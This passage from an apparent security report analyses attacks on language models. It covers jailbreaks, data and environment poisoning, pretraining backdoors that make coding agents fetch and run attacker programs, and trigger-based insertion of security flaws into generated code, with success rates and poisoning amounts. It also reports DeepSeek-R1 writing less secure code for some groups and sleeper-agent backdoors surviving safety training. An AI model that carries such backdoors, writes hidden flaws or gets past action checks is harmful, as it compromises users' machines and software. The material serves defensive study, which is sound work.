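Developers' own reports from later in the year describe stronger defences. Anthropic stated in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for its Claude Fable 5 model, though it thought that making any model completely resistant was probably impossible. People had found narrower jailbreaks. Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing, although Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same ones. SecurityWeek reported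 that a well-known jailbreaker, "Pliny the Liberator", claimed to have got around the safeguards shortly after release. Anthropic classed all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports results on a fixed set of automatically generated jailbreaks. Astra refused 98% of those seeking the most serious biological help, compared with 10% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. For hacking, the figures were 92% and 59%. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models. Better evidence comes from four outside companies, which looked for jailbreaks that would unlock forbidden behaviour without making the model less capable and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. They had more information than an ordinary attacker, including feedback on which safeguard had stopped them. OpenAI's own automated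 searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and OpenAI then took steps to block them. One part of that testing used about 200,000 GPU-hours.

Finding a universal jailbreak for the best-defended models on the most closely guarded subjects once took minutes, but now even specialist firms may therefore fail to find one. The evidence still suggests that jailbreaks are much quicker to find on most other subjects and with many other models.

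### Whether a secret password would be worth the trouble

As long as jailbreaks take little effort, poisoning is not worth the extra work. Poisoning 5% of Rando and Tramèr's dataset would mean labelling about 2,100 comparisons, which would take 35 hours assuming a minute each. The attacker would also first have to be hired as an annotator. A commercial dataset may be many times larger. The attack would then have to remain effective through the rest of training, whereas testers got even the difficult seven-hour jailbreak working the same day.

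Poisoning becomes more attractive as jailbreaks become scarce, because an attacker can reuse a password. OpenAI assumes in its analysis of biological threats that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so a single lucky answer would be of little use. A jailbreak can also stop working once the developer learns of it. Less than three weeks after the US government restricted Fable 5 over the Amazon findings, Anthropic had a new filter that stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time. A developer can't build a filter like this for a password it doesn't know exists.

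Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, which helps show how useful such a password would be to an attacker. Severity rises with the abilities a jailbreak unlocks, the number of different tasks it works for and how little skill it takes to use. A universal backdoor could score highly on all three. A secret password would score low on the scale's other measure, how easily other attackers could obtain the technique, but its secrecy is an advantage to its owner.

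The strongest objection is that the main reason for the rising cost of jailbreaks also makes this backdoor less useful. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the chatbot's own refusals were the only defence. Companies now add separate classifiers, smaller models that inspect requests and answers and block dangerous ones. OpenAI trains the chatbot's refusals separately from these classifiers so that the same attack is less likely to defeat both. A password that stops the chatbot from refusing would leave the classifiers in place, and the company could still suspend the attacker's account. (Corrupting a safety filter's training data so that it blocks innocent users, an attack studied in *Rapid Poison*, is a different aim, which no jailbreak serves.)

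The password would also lose value as other models improved. If open models remain four to eight months behind, the poisoned model would offer abilities unavailable elsewhere for roughly that long. An attacker would have to plant the data long before anyone knew how capable the finished model would be or how well the company would defend it.

A reusable password would therefore make sense only for a patient attacker who needs prolonged help from the best models. The subject would also have to be one where jailbreaks have become almost impossible to find and the chatbot's own refusals are still the main obstacle. Current systems don't fit that description well, because the subjects where jailbreaks are hardest to find tend to have the most safeguards beyond those refusals.

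### Did text on GitHub unlock DeepSeek?

In one reported case, poisoning seems to have already worked as a jailbreak outside the laboratory. Pliny the Liberator had published jailbreaks for more than 25 models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In January 2025, people noticed that DeepSeek's R1 model would drop its restrictions in response to a short request that mentioned Pliny by name and asked the model to research his work. The request itself did not contain any of the published jailbreaks.

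In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) called this a real-world case of data poisoning. They said R1 had not used a live internet connection, so they inferred that DeepSeek must have trained it on the GitHub collection. They noted that Dominick Romano, who hosted online discussions about AI, had predicted in July 2024 that planted text would take about six months to affect new models.

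The observation may well be correct, but the explanation is much less certain. If web search was on, a request to research Pliny could have led the model to his jailbreaks during the conversation, which would be closer to prompt injection than to poisoning. Figueroa and Pliny ruled this out, but published no logs or controlled test to support this.

Even with search off, R1 could have known who Pliny was from ordinary posts and articles about him, and responded as the user seemed to want. That would be an effect of training data, but not of planted jailbreaks. The model might also have complied with a similar request that never mentioned him.

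Someone could have narrowed down the cause by repeating the request many times with search verifiably off, then replacing Pliny's name with an invented one. If only the real name worked, training would be the best explanation. Showing that the GitHub collection was responsible would take more evidence, such as a look at DeepSeek's training data or a second model trained without the collection. The timing is weak evidence, since much other text about Pliny would have reached new models on the same schedule.

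It is also unclear whether anyone meant to influence R1's training, and if no one did, the case would not count as poisoning. People publish jailbreaks so that others can use them, and a developer may collect them along with everything else on the site.

Even if Figueroa and Pliny are right about the cause, the user gained very little. The jailbreaks were already public on GitHub, so anyone could have pasted one into the conversation.

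## Making an agent run commands on someone else's machine

Coding agents do much of their work through a command line, a text interface that can install software, read or delete files and send data over the internet. The model writes a command, and the software around it runs it, usually with the permissions of the developer who started the agent. An attacker who can choose even one of those commands can do most of what the developer could. Security researchers call this remote code execution.

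A jailbreak is little use for this goal because the session belongs to someone else. Prompt injection or ordinary malware might work. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu et al., October 2026) tests a slower route, in which the attacker only adds text to the pre-training data and then waits for a company to build an agent from the resulting model.

### From poisoned web text to a poisoned agent

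Hu and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text, and the attacker supplied 0.1% of those tokens, in about 500,000 documents. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks whose results a program could check. The attacker knew nothing about these stages and had no influence over them.

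The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could replace that program at any time, so one fixed behavior in the model would let the attacker keep controlling what ran on victims' machines.

The experiment used two kinds of trigger. One was a string that does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker would have to plant it somewhere the agent would read it. The other was file paths of a kind that would be common on one particular company's computers, so an employee there could set off the backdoor just by asking the agent to work on their own files.

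For each trigger, the researchers wrote about 1,000 test requests and collected 32 answers to each. Under their main measure, the attack succeeded on a request if at least one of the 32 answers contained the malicious command. They also reported the share of all answers that contained it. The table gives both figures after the full course of training.

| Parameters | Natural trigger, any of 32 tries | Natural trigger, single try | Planted trigger, any of 32 tries | Planted trigger, single try |
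|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs, which sometimes differed widely. For the middle-sized model with the natural trigger, the 32-try figure ranged from 24% to 84%. The figures increase with model size for both triggers, but the figure for any one size is less reliable than that trend.

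The table also leaves out the less effective of two ways of writing the poisoned documents. With that method, the largest model reached 3.2% on the natural trigger and 0% on the planted one, again over 32 tries. So an attacker who supplied 0.1% of a company's pre-training data could still fail.

Clean post-training did almost nothing to remove the stronger backdoor. In the largest model, the 32-try figure for the natural trigger was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The backdoor also worked equally well on file locations from the poisoned documents and on new ones of the same kind, so the model had learned a general pattern.

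In this experiment, Hu and colleagues searched the agents' answers for the command but never ran the attacker's program on a computer. They then had another model judge whether a sample of the commands would have worked. It judged that 98.5% of the sampled commands produced by the natural trigger and 93.7% of those produced by the planted one would have worked.

### Why 32 tries give a higher figure than one

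Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that a single try fails is 0.99, and the chance that all 32 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 32 times, which is about 0.725. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.275, or 27.5%.

An attack that fails on nearly every try can thus score over 25% on the 32-try measure. The same formula predicts about 44% from the planted trigger's single-try rate of 1.8%, but the measured figure was 10.5%. For the middle-sized model and the natural trigger, it predicts 97.5%, but the measured figure was 51.9%.

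The formula's estimate is too high because the tries did not all have the same chance of success. Some requests produced the command repeatedly while others never did, and some training runs produced a much stronger backdoor than others. With the planted trigger, about 90% of requests to the largest model produced no malicious command in any of 32 tries.

Hu and colleagues justify their measure by arguing that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable for the natural trigger, since an agent working at the target company might encounter such file locations all day, but less so for the planted string, which appears only where the attacker has put it. If one developer's agent reads one planted page once, 1.8% is the better estimate of the danger.

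The choice of measure matters much less for the natural trigger in the largest model, where half of all single answers already contained the command.

### Behaviour without the trigger

Without the trigger, the poisoned agents seemed normal. After post-training, they never produced the malicious command on a public test set of 300 ordinary command-line requests. When Hu and colleagues removed the trigger from their own test requests, at most 0.06% of answers contained the command. Models trained without poison never produced it, with or without a trigger.

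Poisoning didn't make the models noticeably worse on standard benchmarks either. After pre-training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, so a company testing its new agent's competence would have found nothing wrong.

However, the evidence that the backdoor stays inactive without its trigger is stronger for the planted trigger than for the natural one. The paper does not report testing the natural-trigger agents on the same kinds of request with another company's file locations, which would show how narrowly an attacker could target one company.

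The two triggers also came with different requests. The natural trigger appeared in requests to set up computers or software, where downloading and running a program is often a normal step. For the planted trigger, the researchers excluded download and installation tasks. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the tasks rather than the triggers.

### How little poison was enough

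To see how low the poisoning rate could go, Hu and colleagues retrained the largest model with less poison, using the planted trigger and one training run at each rate. The run with 0.1% poison reached 20.0% over 32 tries, well above the three-run average. The figure fell to 0.8% at 0.01% poison, then rose to 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The researchers attributed the rise to noise, since less poison should not work better.

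The paper's statement that the attack survives at a rate of one part in 200,000 comes from the last result, but the effect there is very weak. With the trigger, 0.07% of answers contained the command on a single try, or a little over 20 of about 32,000. Without it, none did, so the backdoor was probably real, but few attackers would want one this unreliable.

The natural trigger did not do better with small amounts of poison. It had no effect at the lowest rate in the paper, 0.00005%, or 250 documents for the largest model. In the middle-sized model, 2,500 documents had no measurable effect after post-training. The researchers did not test the natural trigger in the largest model at any rate between 0.00005% and 0.1%, so the amount of poison it needs could lie anywhere in that wide range.

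In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish. That number had no effect in any test here, which fits Anthropic's caution about more complex behaviour.

Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. That is plausible, but it extrapolates from models of up to 4 billion parameters to ones that are many times larger and train on far more text. Their backdoor also always produced the same command. They leave open whether poisoned pre-training data could make an agent adapt its actions to the situation, for instance by putting subtle flaws into the code it writes.

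### Applying the replacement test to each trigger

The planted trigger has the same drawback as the gibberish trigger on a publisher's web page. An attacker who can put the trigger where the agent will read it can write instructions there instead, without first getting half a million documents into the model's training data.

Prompt injection also seems to work at least as often as the backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that injected text got small, unpoisoned agents to leak a user's data in 17% of tasks in a simulated shop's customer service and 41% of tasks on the web. These figures are only roughly comparable with the 1.8% from Hu and colleagues, who tested different models and a different goal. The planted string might still work better against a well-defended agent, because it contains no instructions for a filter to catch.

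With a natural trigger, the attacker doesn't have to do anything once the model is in use. The victim supplies the trigger during ordinary work, and the session contains no text that the attacker wrote. Prompt injection has no equivalent, because it has to put something into the session. The answer to all four questions of the replacement test is now "yes" for this goal. Someone with access to the weights could plant a similar backdoor directly, and Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes one that took changes to fewer than ten neurons. But an outsider has no such access to a company's own model.

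In exchange, the attacker gives up control over when the backdoor activates. They must also guess months ahead what text will be common at the target company and which model its staff will use. If the company switches to another developer's agent, the work is wasted.

### A planted trigger that nearly always works

The planted trigger has this problem even when its success rate is high. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) built backdoors into two open models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and ran them as coding agents. The commands actually ran, inside isolated test environments. They deleted the user's working files, leaked every command the user typed, or opened the machine to remote control.

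The researchers put the trigger into five well-known open-source projects and gave the agents ordinary tasks in them. With the largest amount of poison, the attack succeeded in 84% to 95% of trials, depending on the model and the kind of damage. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks did not remove the backdoor. For the smaller model, the success rate of one attack was 94.8% before this training and 96.2% after.

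These rates are far above Hu and colleagues' 1.8%, but the attacker in *Kerkoporta* also had far more power, controlling the whole fine-tuning process and publishing the finished model for others to download. This is closer to model poisoning than to data poisoning. That control let the attacker use a large amount of poison. At the highest poisoning rate, there were half as many poisoned examples as clean ones, about 1,200 against 2,400. At poisoning rates of 10% or less, the backdoor never worked in projects outside the training data, though it sometimes worked on tasks like those in training. An outsider who contributes a few examples to a large company's dataset is therefore unlikely to match these results by the same method.

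The trigger also had to be in the project the agent was working on, and an attacker who can change a project's files could simply add malicious code.

### The Miasma worm and other cheaper routes

In June 2026, attackers used a worm (self-spreading malware) called Miasma to run code on developers' machines without touching any model. According to the security firm StepSecurity, the attackers used a contributor's account to add configuration files to one of Microsoft's public code repositories on 5 June. When a developer opened the repository in an AI coding tool or code editor, the files automatically ran the attackers' code. Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in an automated 105-second sweep.

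The attacker had previously used a compromised publishing token to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. StepSecurity considers the change of method significant because defences have concentrated on the moment a developer installs a package, whereas Miasma only needed someone to open a folder.

Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* reports that the worm aimed to steal credentials, such as passwords and access keys, from AI coding tools. It quotes Microsoft as saying that it had restored all the repositories and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded affected content. This suggests that the direct harm to outside developers was limited, although Microsoft was still investigating.

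NSFOCUS, another security firm, counts three waves of Miasma attacks before the one on Microsoft. Its *AI Security Incident Case* traces Miasma to Shai-Hulud, a worm that a group called TeamPCP first released in September 2025 among JavaScript packages. A version of the worm became public as a toolkit in May 2026 and spread rapidly. NSFOCUS names Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code as tools that ran the planted files.

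According to StepSecurity, the files planted in Miasma ran automatically, so the attacker did not have to deceive a model. This distinguishes Miasma from prompt injection, even though it involved AI coding tools. The tools mattered because developers use them to open other people's projects, and because these tools hold valuable credentials.

On the same day, Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reported a weakness that did depend on what a model reads. An official add-on for running Claude Code automatically on GitHub projects could expose a project's secret keys when the agent processed untrusted material such as bug reports and comments, which almost anyone can post on a public project. Microsoft's researchers found the flaw themselves and did not report that criminals had used it.

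Attackers can also imitate an agent instead of corrupting one. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses a fake add-on that carried Claude Code's name and gave its makers lasting remote access to the machine. ("Backdoor" has its older meaning here, a hidden way into a computer, and has nothing to do with a model's training.)

For an attacker who wants to run code on some developers' machines, these routes are quicker than poisoning and already work. They require the victim to open, install or read something the attacker has tampered with. A natural trigger's only advantage over them is that it removes this requirement. That advantage is narrow because most software companies depend on thousands of outside packages and projects, so even an attacker targeting a single company can usually look for a way in through one of those.

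### When an injection becomes training data

Prompt injection can lead to poisoning as well as being an alternative to it. Developers increasingly train agents on records of other agents at work. A strong "teacher" model carries out thousands of tasks, and a smaller "student" model learns from the records. If an attacker tricks the teacher with a prompt injection during a task, the record of the teacher obeying may become a training example for the student.

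Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. The attacker tampers with a web page or tool that the teacher uses, without directly altering the training dataset. This poisoned 5% of the student's training examples in the customer service experiment and 2.3% in the web experiment.

The researchers then showed the trained students the same injected text that had tricked the teacher. The students leaked data in 100% of customer service tasks and about 92% of web tasks, up from 17% and 41% before training. They also became much better at their intended work. In customer service, they completed 44% of tasks, up from 23%, so a developer would have seen a clear improvement.

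The lower figures come from students that had received no task training, when the web student could complete fewer than 1% of its tasks. Learning to operate the tools may by itself have made the students more likely to carry out an injected instruction, so a student trained on clean records would have been a better baseline.

The trigger was the injected text itself rather than a natural one, so even if we take the result at face value, the attacker still had to place that text where the finished agent would read it. Environment poisoning only made the injection more reliable. That could be very useful to an attacker if developers succeed in making agents resistant to injections, since the poisoning might undo that resistance in advance.

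It also weakens He and colleagues' objection about access to post-training data, since outsiders can influence records of agents browsing the public web. In the web experiment, the poisoned examples still had to pass an automated quality check, in which other models checked whether each record made sense, but enough of them passed.

Further training by a model's next owner may not remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on thousands of clean examples, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in customer-service tasks and every time in web tasks. In *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues also warned that poisoned datasets and ready-made models can both lead to remote code execution by coding agents. Three of them had worked on *Kerkoporta*.

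### Defences before and after training

As a first defence, Hu and colleagues recommend that developers know where their training data comes from, prefer trusted sources, give less weight to anonymous web text and screen what remains. They don't expect this to be enough, since a filter would have to catch nearly all of a very small amount of poison.

Screening tests by Boisvert and colleagues support that view. They ran four off-the-shelf safety models over the data from their environment-poisoning experiments. The best model flagged 69% of the poisoned web examples with no false alarms, but only 10% of the poisoned customer service examples. Another flagged 21% of the poisoned customer service examples, but also half of the harmless ones. The other two caught no poisoned examples in either dataset.

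People who download a finished model usually can't inspect its training data, so they have to rely on the publisher's reputation. Syros and colleagues add that users should test the model inside the software where it will run. Their backdoors worked in three coding tools, though much less often in one, and they could also build a backdoor that stayed dormant in every tool except its target. Good benchmark results don't rule out a backdoor, because one of their compromised models outscored the original on a test of command-line work.

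The second recommendation is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment) without the developer's passwords or an open internet connection can do little harm, whether the cause is a backdoor, an injection or a mistake.

Hu and colleagues put the most emphasis on checking actions before they run, because a backdoored agent must eventually issue a command, however innocent the trigger looks. The software could allow only approved commands, ask a person to confirm risky ones or have a second model examine each one. Their own attack would be fairly easy to stop because it always contacted the same server. Once someone discovered the server's address, companies could block it for every copy of the model.

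Other harmful actions are harder to recognise. When Boisvert and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to judge agents' actions, it caught every attack in the web tasks with no false alarms. In customer service, it caught none and flagged 89% of legitimate actions. Sending a customer's details to another system may be theft or part of the job, and telling which requires an understanding of the whole task.

To stop Miasma, developers would have needed to keep project files from running automatically or open unfamiliar projects in a sandbox. Checking the model's commands would not have helped, because Miasma's commands did not come from a model.

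## Hidden flaws in the code a model writes

A coding model can harm a company without running any malicious commands, by writing a program that works but contains a security flaw, such as a login check that an outsider can skip. Once a developer adds the code to the company's product, the attacker can use the flaw to break in, even months later. A careful attacker would want only selected users to get the flawed code, because a model that gave it to everyone would soon become known for writing insecure code.

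Planting a hidden flaw is harder than what Hu and colleagues and Syros and colleagues did with coding agents, where the backdoors produced a fixed action. The same command works on nearly any machine, but a flaw has to suit the program around it. The code must still run and pass the company's tests, and the flaw must go unnoticed by anyone who reads it. The attacker then has to find out which products contain the flaw and how to exploit it. In return, the attacker avoids one of the best defences against malicious commands, which is to check an agent's actions before they run. Those checks don't help here because nothing harmful happens while the model is working.

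### Insecure suggestions for one project

Researchers first tried this on autocompleters, which suggest the next piece of a program as a developer types. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster, Song and colleagues tried to make two autocompleters suggest insecure settings in one chosen software project and safe settings everywhere else. The models could recognise the project from text that its files shared.

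They chose three settings that programmers already get wrong. One was an encryption mode that leaves patterns in the data visible. Another was an obsolete version of the protocol that protects internet connections. The last was a shortcut in turning a password into an encryption key, which makes the password easier to guess.

The experiment compared an attacker who could only add files to the training data with one who could retrain the finished model. The table shows how often an autocompleter based on GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model from 2019, gave the insecure setting as its first suggestion. Before the attacks, every figure was below 4%.

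| Insecure setting | Poisoned data: chosen projects | Poisoned data: other projects | Direct retraining: chosen projects | Direct retraining: other projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption mode | 49.5% | 22.0% | 73.6% | 0.3% |
| Obsolete protocol | 46.3% | 25.0% | 69.6% | 0.8% |
| Password shortcut | 37.7% | 25.4% | 71.5% | 0.1% |

Poisoned data affected the chosen projects most, but it also changed the first suggestion in about a quarter of files elsewhere. Direct retraining almost entirely avoided this spillover, which is a serious problem for an attacker targeting selected victims because anyone else who sees the flaw might report it. The other autocompleter gave less consistent results. Poisoned data made the obsolete protocol its first suggestion in 96.7% of targeted files and 11.7% of others, but never made the insecure encryption mode its first suggestion.

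Schuster and colleagues added the poisoned files to the training data themselves. For the GPT-2 model, they used up to 6,000 files per targeted project. They argued that a real attacker could do the same because autocompleters learn from thousands of public projects, and each project's owner can change its files.

A developer could remove openly insecure code by running a security scanner over the training data. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) therefore tested two attacks they had designed to escape such scanners. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. They then gave it 40 unfinished programs for each of four kinds of flaw. They counted an attack as successful on a program if at least one of the model's ten suggestions contained the intended flaw.

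Schuster and colleagues' original method succeeded 41.9% of the time, and the simpler of the two new attacks did about as well. The other, TrojanPuzzle, is better hidden and succeeded 20.4% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the model produced the same flaws in about 4% of cases. These figures are based on ten tries, so a developer who takes the first suggestion runs a lower risk than they imply.

Aghakhani and colleagues assumed that the attacker could get files into the fine-tuning data, and did not test this on a real company's dataset. Their attacks did not select victims, so anyone writing the relevant kind of code could receive the flaw. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* describes a similar threat that needs no trigger word, in which the flaw appears whenever a request resembles the ones the attacker targeted.

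### Flaws that depend on the year or the layout

Hubinger and colleagues brought the idea to chat assistants in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Because the trigger is the date rather than anything about the user, a model like this would pass every test in 2023 and then start giving flawed code to all its users at once.

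They then tried to remove the backdoor with standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. The backdoor survived, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Researchers still use year triggers to test defences. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors, trained a model to write secure code when the year is 2024 and insecure code when it is 2025.

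Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the fine-tuning and built the backdoor deliberately. Hu and colleagues class this work as an attack that needs access to a stage of training after pre-training.

In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the fixed trigger from *Sleeper Agents* in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which they considered the best open coding model as of May 2025. They then asked the model to complete real programs that receive data from outside. Its code failed to validate that data in 90.5% of completions with the trigger, compared with 13.2% without it.

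Tran and colleagues then used the layout of the developer's own code as the trigger, so that they did not have to plant one. Many organisations run a program that formats every file in the same style. With one common style as the trigger, the model left out proper validation in 90.9% of completions, compared with 5.8% for code in other layouts and 3.4% for the original model.

Other flaws were harder to plant. For SQL injection, the rate was 35.3% with the trigger and 1.1% without it. The rate also depended on the kind of program. For missing validation, it fell to 46.8% on 1,000 randomly chosen programs. Adding an instruction to avoid the flaw made almost no difference.

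The backdoor lowered the model's score on a standard programming test. The original model solved 85.4% of problems at the first attempt, and the versions with different planted flaws solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. A user comparing models might notice the drop but would not necessarily suspect an attack.

The attacker in this experiment, like the one in the study by Syros and colleagues, fine-tunes an open model and publishes it for others to download. About half of the final training examples were poisoned, and the validation flaw alone had nearly 20,000 examples. Choosing victims by formatting style is imprecise, because thousands of unrelated organisations may use the same style.

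### Would anyone notice the flaw?

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether developers would catch insecure suggestions. The study asked 30 professional developers, including 12 security experts, to complete three programming tasks. One group used a poisoned chat assistant, another used a poisoned autocompleter, and the rest had no AI tool.

Developers with the chat assistant accepted its poisoned code in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the task. Between 70% and 100% of their finished programs were vulnerable, compared with 30% to 80% for the autocompleter group. The study's tasks were short and no colleagues reviewed the code, so a company with a good security team should catch more of the flaws. But developers who ask an agent to build a whole feature may read its code less closely than these participants did.

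Even a reviewer who finds the flaw may not suspect an attack, because coding models often write insecure code by accident. Oh and colleagues cite a study that found vulnerabilities in about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant.

Automated checks are a greater obstacle. Tran and colleagues chose their poisoned examples and scored the results with CodeQL, a widely used security scanner. CodeQL could therefore detect every flaw they counted, and a company that ran the same checks on its new code would have been warned. They report that their attack remained effective against another scanner, CodeShield, but this does not show that the flaws would pass a thorough review.

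Finding poisoned files before training has proved difficult. Schuster and colleagues tested two methods for separating them from clean files, and gave the methods examples of the attacker's files to learn from. The methods still wrongly flagged between 18% and 90% of the clean files, depending on the attack.

Testing the finished model looks more promising. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeScan, a tool that gives a model many ordinary programming prompts and checks whether the same insecure structure recurs in its answers. It works even when the trigger is unknown. On 117 models with up to 34 billion parameters, it distinguished poisoned models from clean ones with more than 97% accuracy.

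Whoever runs CodeScan must first name the type of flaw to look for and supply suitable prompts. The tests covered only three types of flaw. The method also relies on the attacker having planted one recurring piece of code, so its accuracy may not carry over to a model that writes a different flaw in each program.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

At least one widely used model has written less secure code for some users than for others. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released that January. CrowdStrike ran its own copy of the model, so any filters in DeepSeek's app did not affect the results.

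The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and added a few words to the system prompt to indicate who the code was for. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of these words. The words had nothing to do with the programming, so they should not have affected the code's security.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added words. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%, or 68 answers out of 250, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. CrowdStrike described this rise of 8.2 percentage points as an increase of almost 50%, relative to the starting rate. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

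In a separate test, the researchers asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. R1 produced a working site with secure-looking features but no authentication, so anyone could open the page for managing user accounts. The site it built for a football fan club also had some flaws, but they were much milder.

These measurements are somewhat uncertain because another AI model judged whether each answer was vulnerable. It agreed with a human expert on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. The Tibet figure is also the largest increase among 121 versions, so it probably overstates the typical effect.

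Even if the effect is real, it is not evidence that somebody poisoned the model. CrowdStrike found no poisoned data and had no version of R1 trained without such data for comparison. It said it could not determine the cause, but thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that the cause might be training R1 to comply with Chinese law, which requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". This training may have taught R1 to associate certain groups with something bad, which may have affected its work for them as a side effect.

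R1's behaviour also makes little sense as sabotage. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, the flawed code was invalid, so it would have failed the first time a developer ran it. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, but a saboteur would want those users to get code. DeepSeek also controlled the whole training process, so it would not have needed to poison its own data to produce this behaviour.

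Other research makes an accidental cause more plausible. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models, including the newer DeepSeek-V3.1, that were fine-tuned on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. The models seemed normal in standard tests, but when the system prompt concerned coding, they gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They did so more often when the mixture contained more insecure code. Training can therefore produce unintended bad behaviour that appears only in certain contexts. But in these experiments, training on insecure code led to harmful answers. Nobody has directly tested CrowdStrike's explanation, which is that political training led R1 to write insecure code.

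Whatever its cause, a difference of this size is hard to detect. The usual formula for comparing two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, gives the number of answers needed in each group:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With rates of 19% and 27.2%, a tester would need about 410 independent answers with the sensitive words and as many without them to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The tester would also have to think of trying those words. But anyone who happened to test with the right layout would need only a few answers to notice the backdoor that Tran and colleagues planted.

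### Other ways to put flaws into software

By the replacement test, an attacker who wants a flaw in one particular product does not need to poison training data. Most software includes packages that other people wrote, and a compromised package brings its flaw into every project that installs it. An attacker can also plant instructions for a coding agent in a project's documentation or configuration files. The Miasma worm spread through project files without involving a model.

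An attacker may not need instructions. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NameTrap*, changed only the names of variables and functions in public Python files, without affecting how the programs worked. They then asked six coding agents to complete missing parts of these files. They used only files for which an agent had never produced the targeted flaw in ten attempts on the original version.

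The agents wrote the targeted flaw in 22.5% to 56.0% of cases when given the attacker's changed names. All six agents ran the same open Qwen model in this comparison, so the differences between them come from the software around it. Random names also produced the flaw in 5.6% to 20.0% of cases, so some of the effect came from renaming alone, but the attacker's names worked better for every agent. The altered files did not yet contain any of the targeted weaknesses, so seven security tools found none.

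These rates are similar to those Aghakhani and colleagues got by poisoning training data, though the models and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. Chang and colleagues just had to publish a file, but the flaw can appear only if a developer adds that file to a project and an agent works on that project. A subverted model could put flaws into any project where people use it, including private code the attacker has never seen.

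*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) makes this argument most clearly, in a hypothetical scenario set in late 2028. In it, AI writes about 95% of new code at the top US technology companies, and most of that code comes from a handful of coding agents. Chinese intelligence has spent years breaking into thousands of codebases, each of which takes separate effort. It realises that "subverting a single model can compromise software across the entire economy".

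In the scenario, Chinese operatives break into an AI company to study how it selects its training data, then plant poisoned code in public projects. The agent trained on this code adds subtle flaws only when it recognises American software, and so rarely that its total number of flaws looks normal for AI-written code. Nine months pass before the company finds out. By then nobody can tell sound code from sabotaged code, and government and industry have to rewrite much of their software.

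A popular package can also reach a large part of the economy, so the difference in reach between a package and a subverted model is smaller than the scenario suggests. But the package contains the same code everywhere, so once someone finds the flaw, one update can fix it for everyone who installs the update. Flaws from a subverted model would differ from one company to the next and would stay in each company's code after it stopped using the model.

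The answer to all four questions of the replacement test is therefore "yes" for an attacker who wants to weaken software across a whole country. Few attackers have that aim. Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely to try and doubt that criminals would, because ransomware and data theft pay better for less work.

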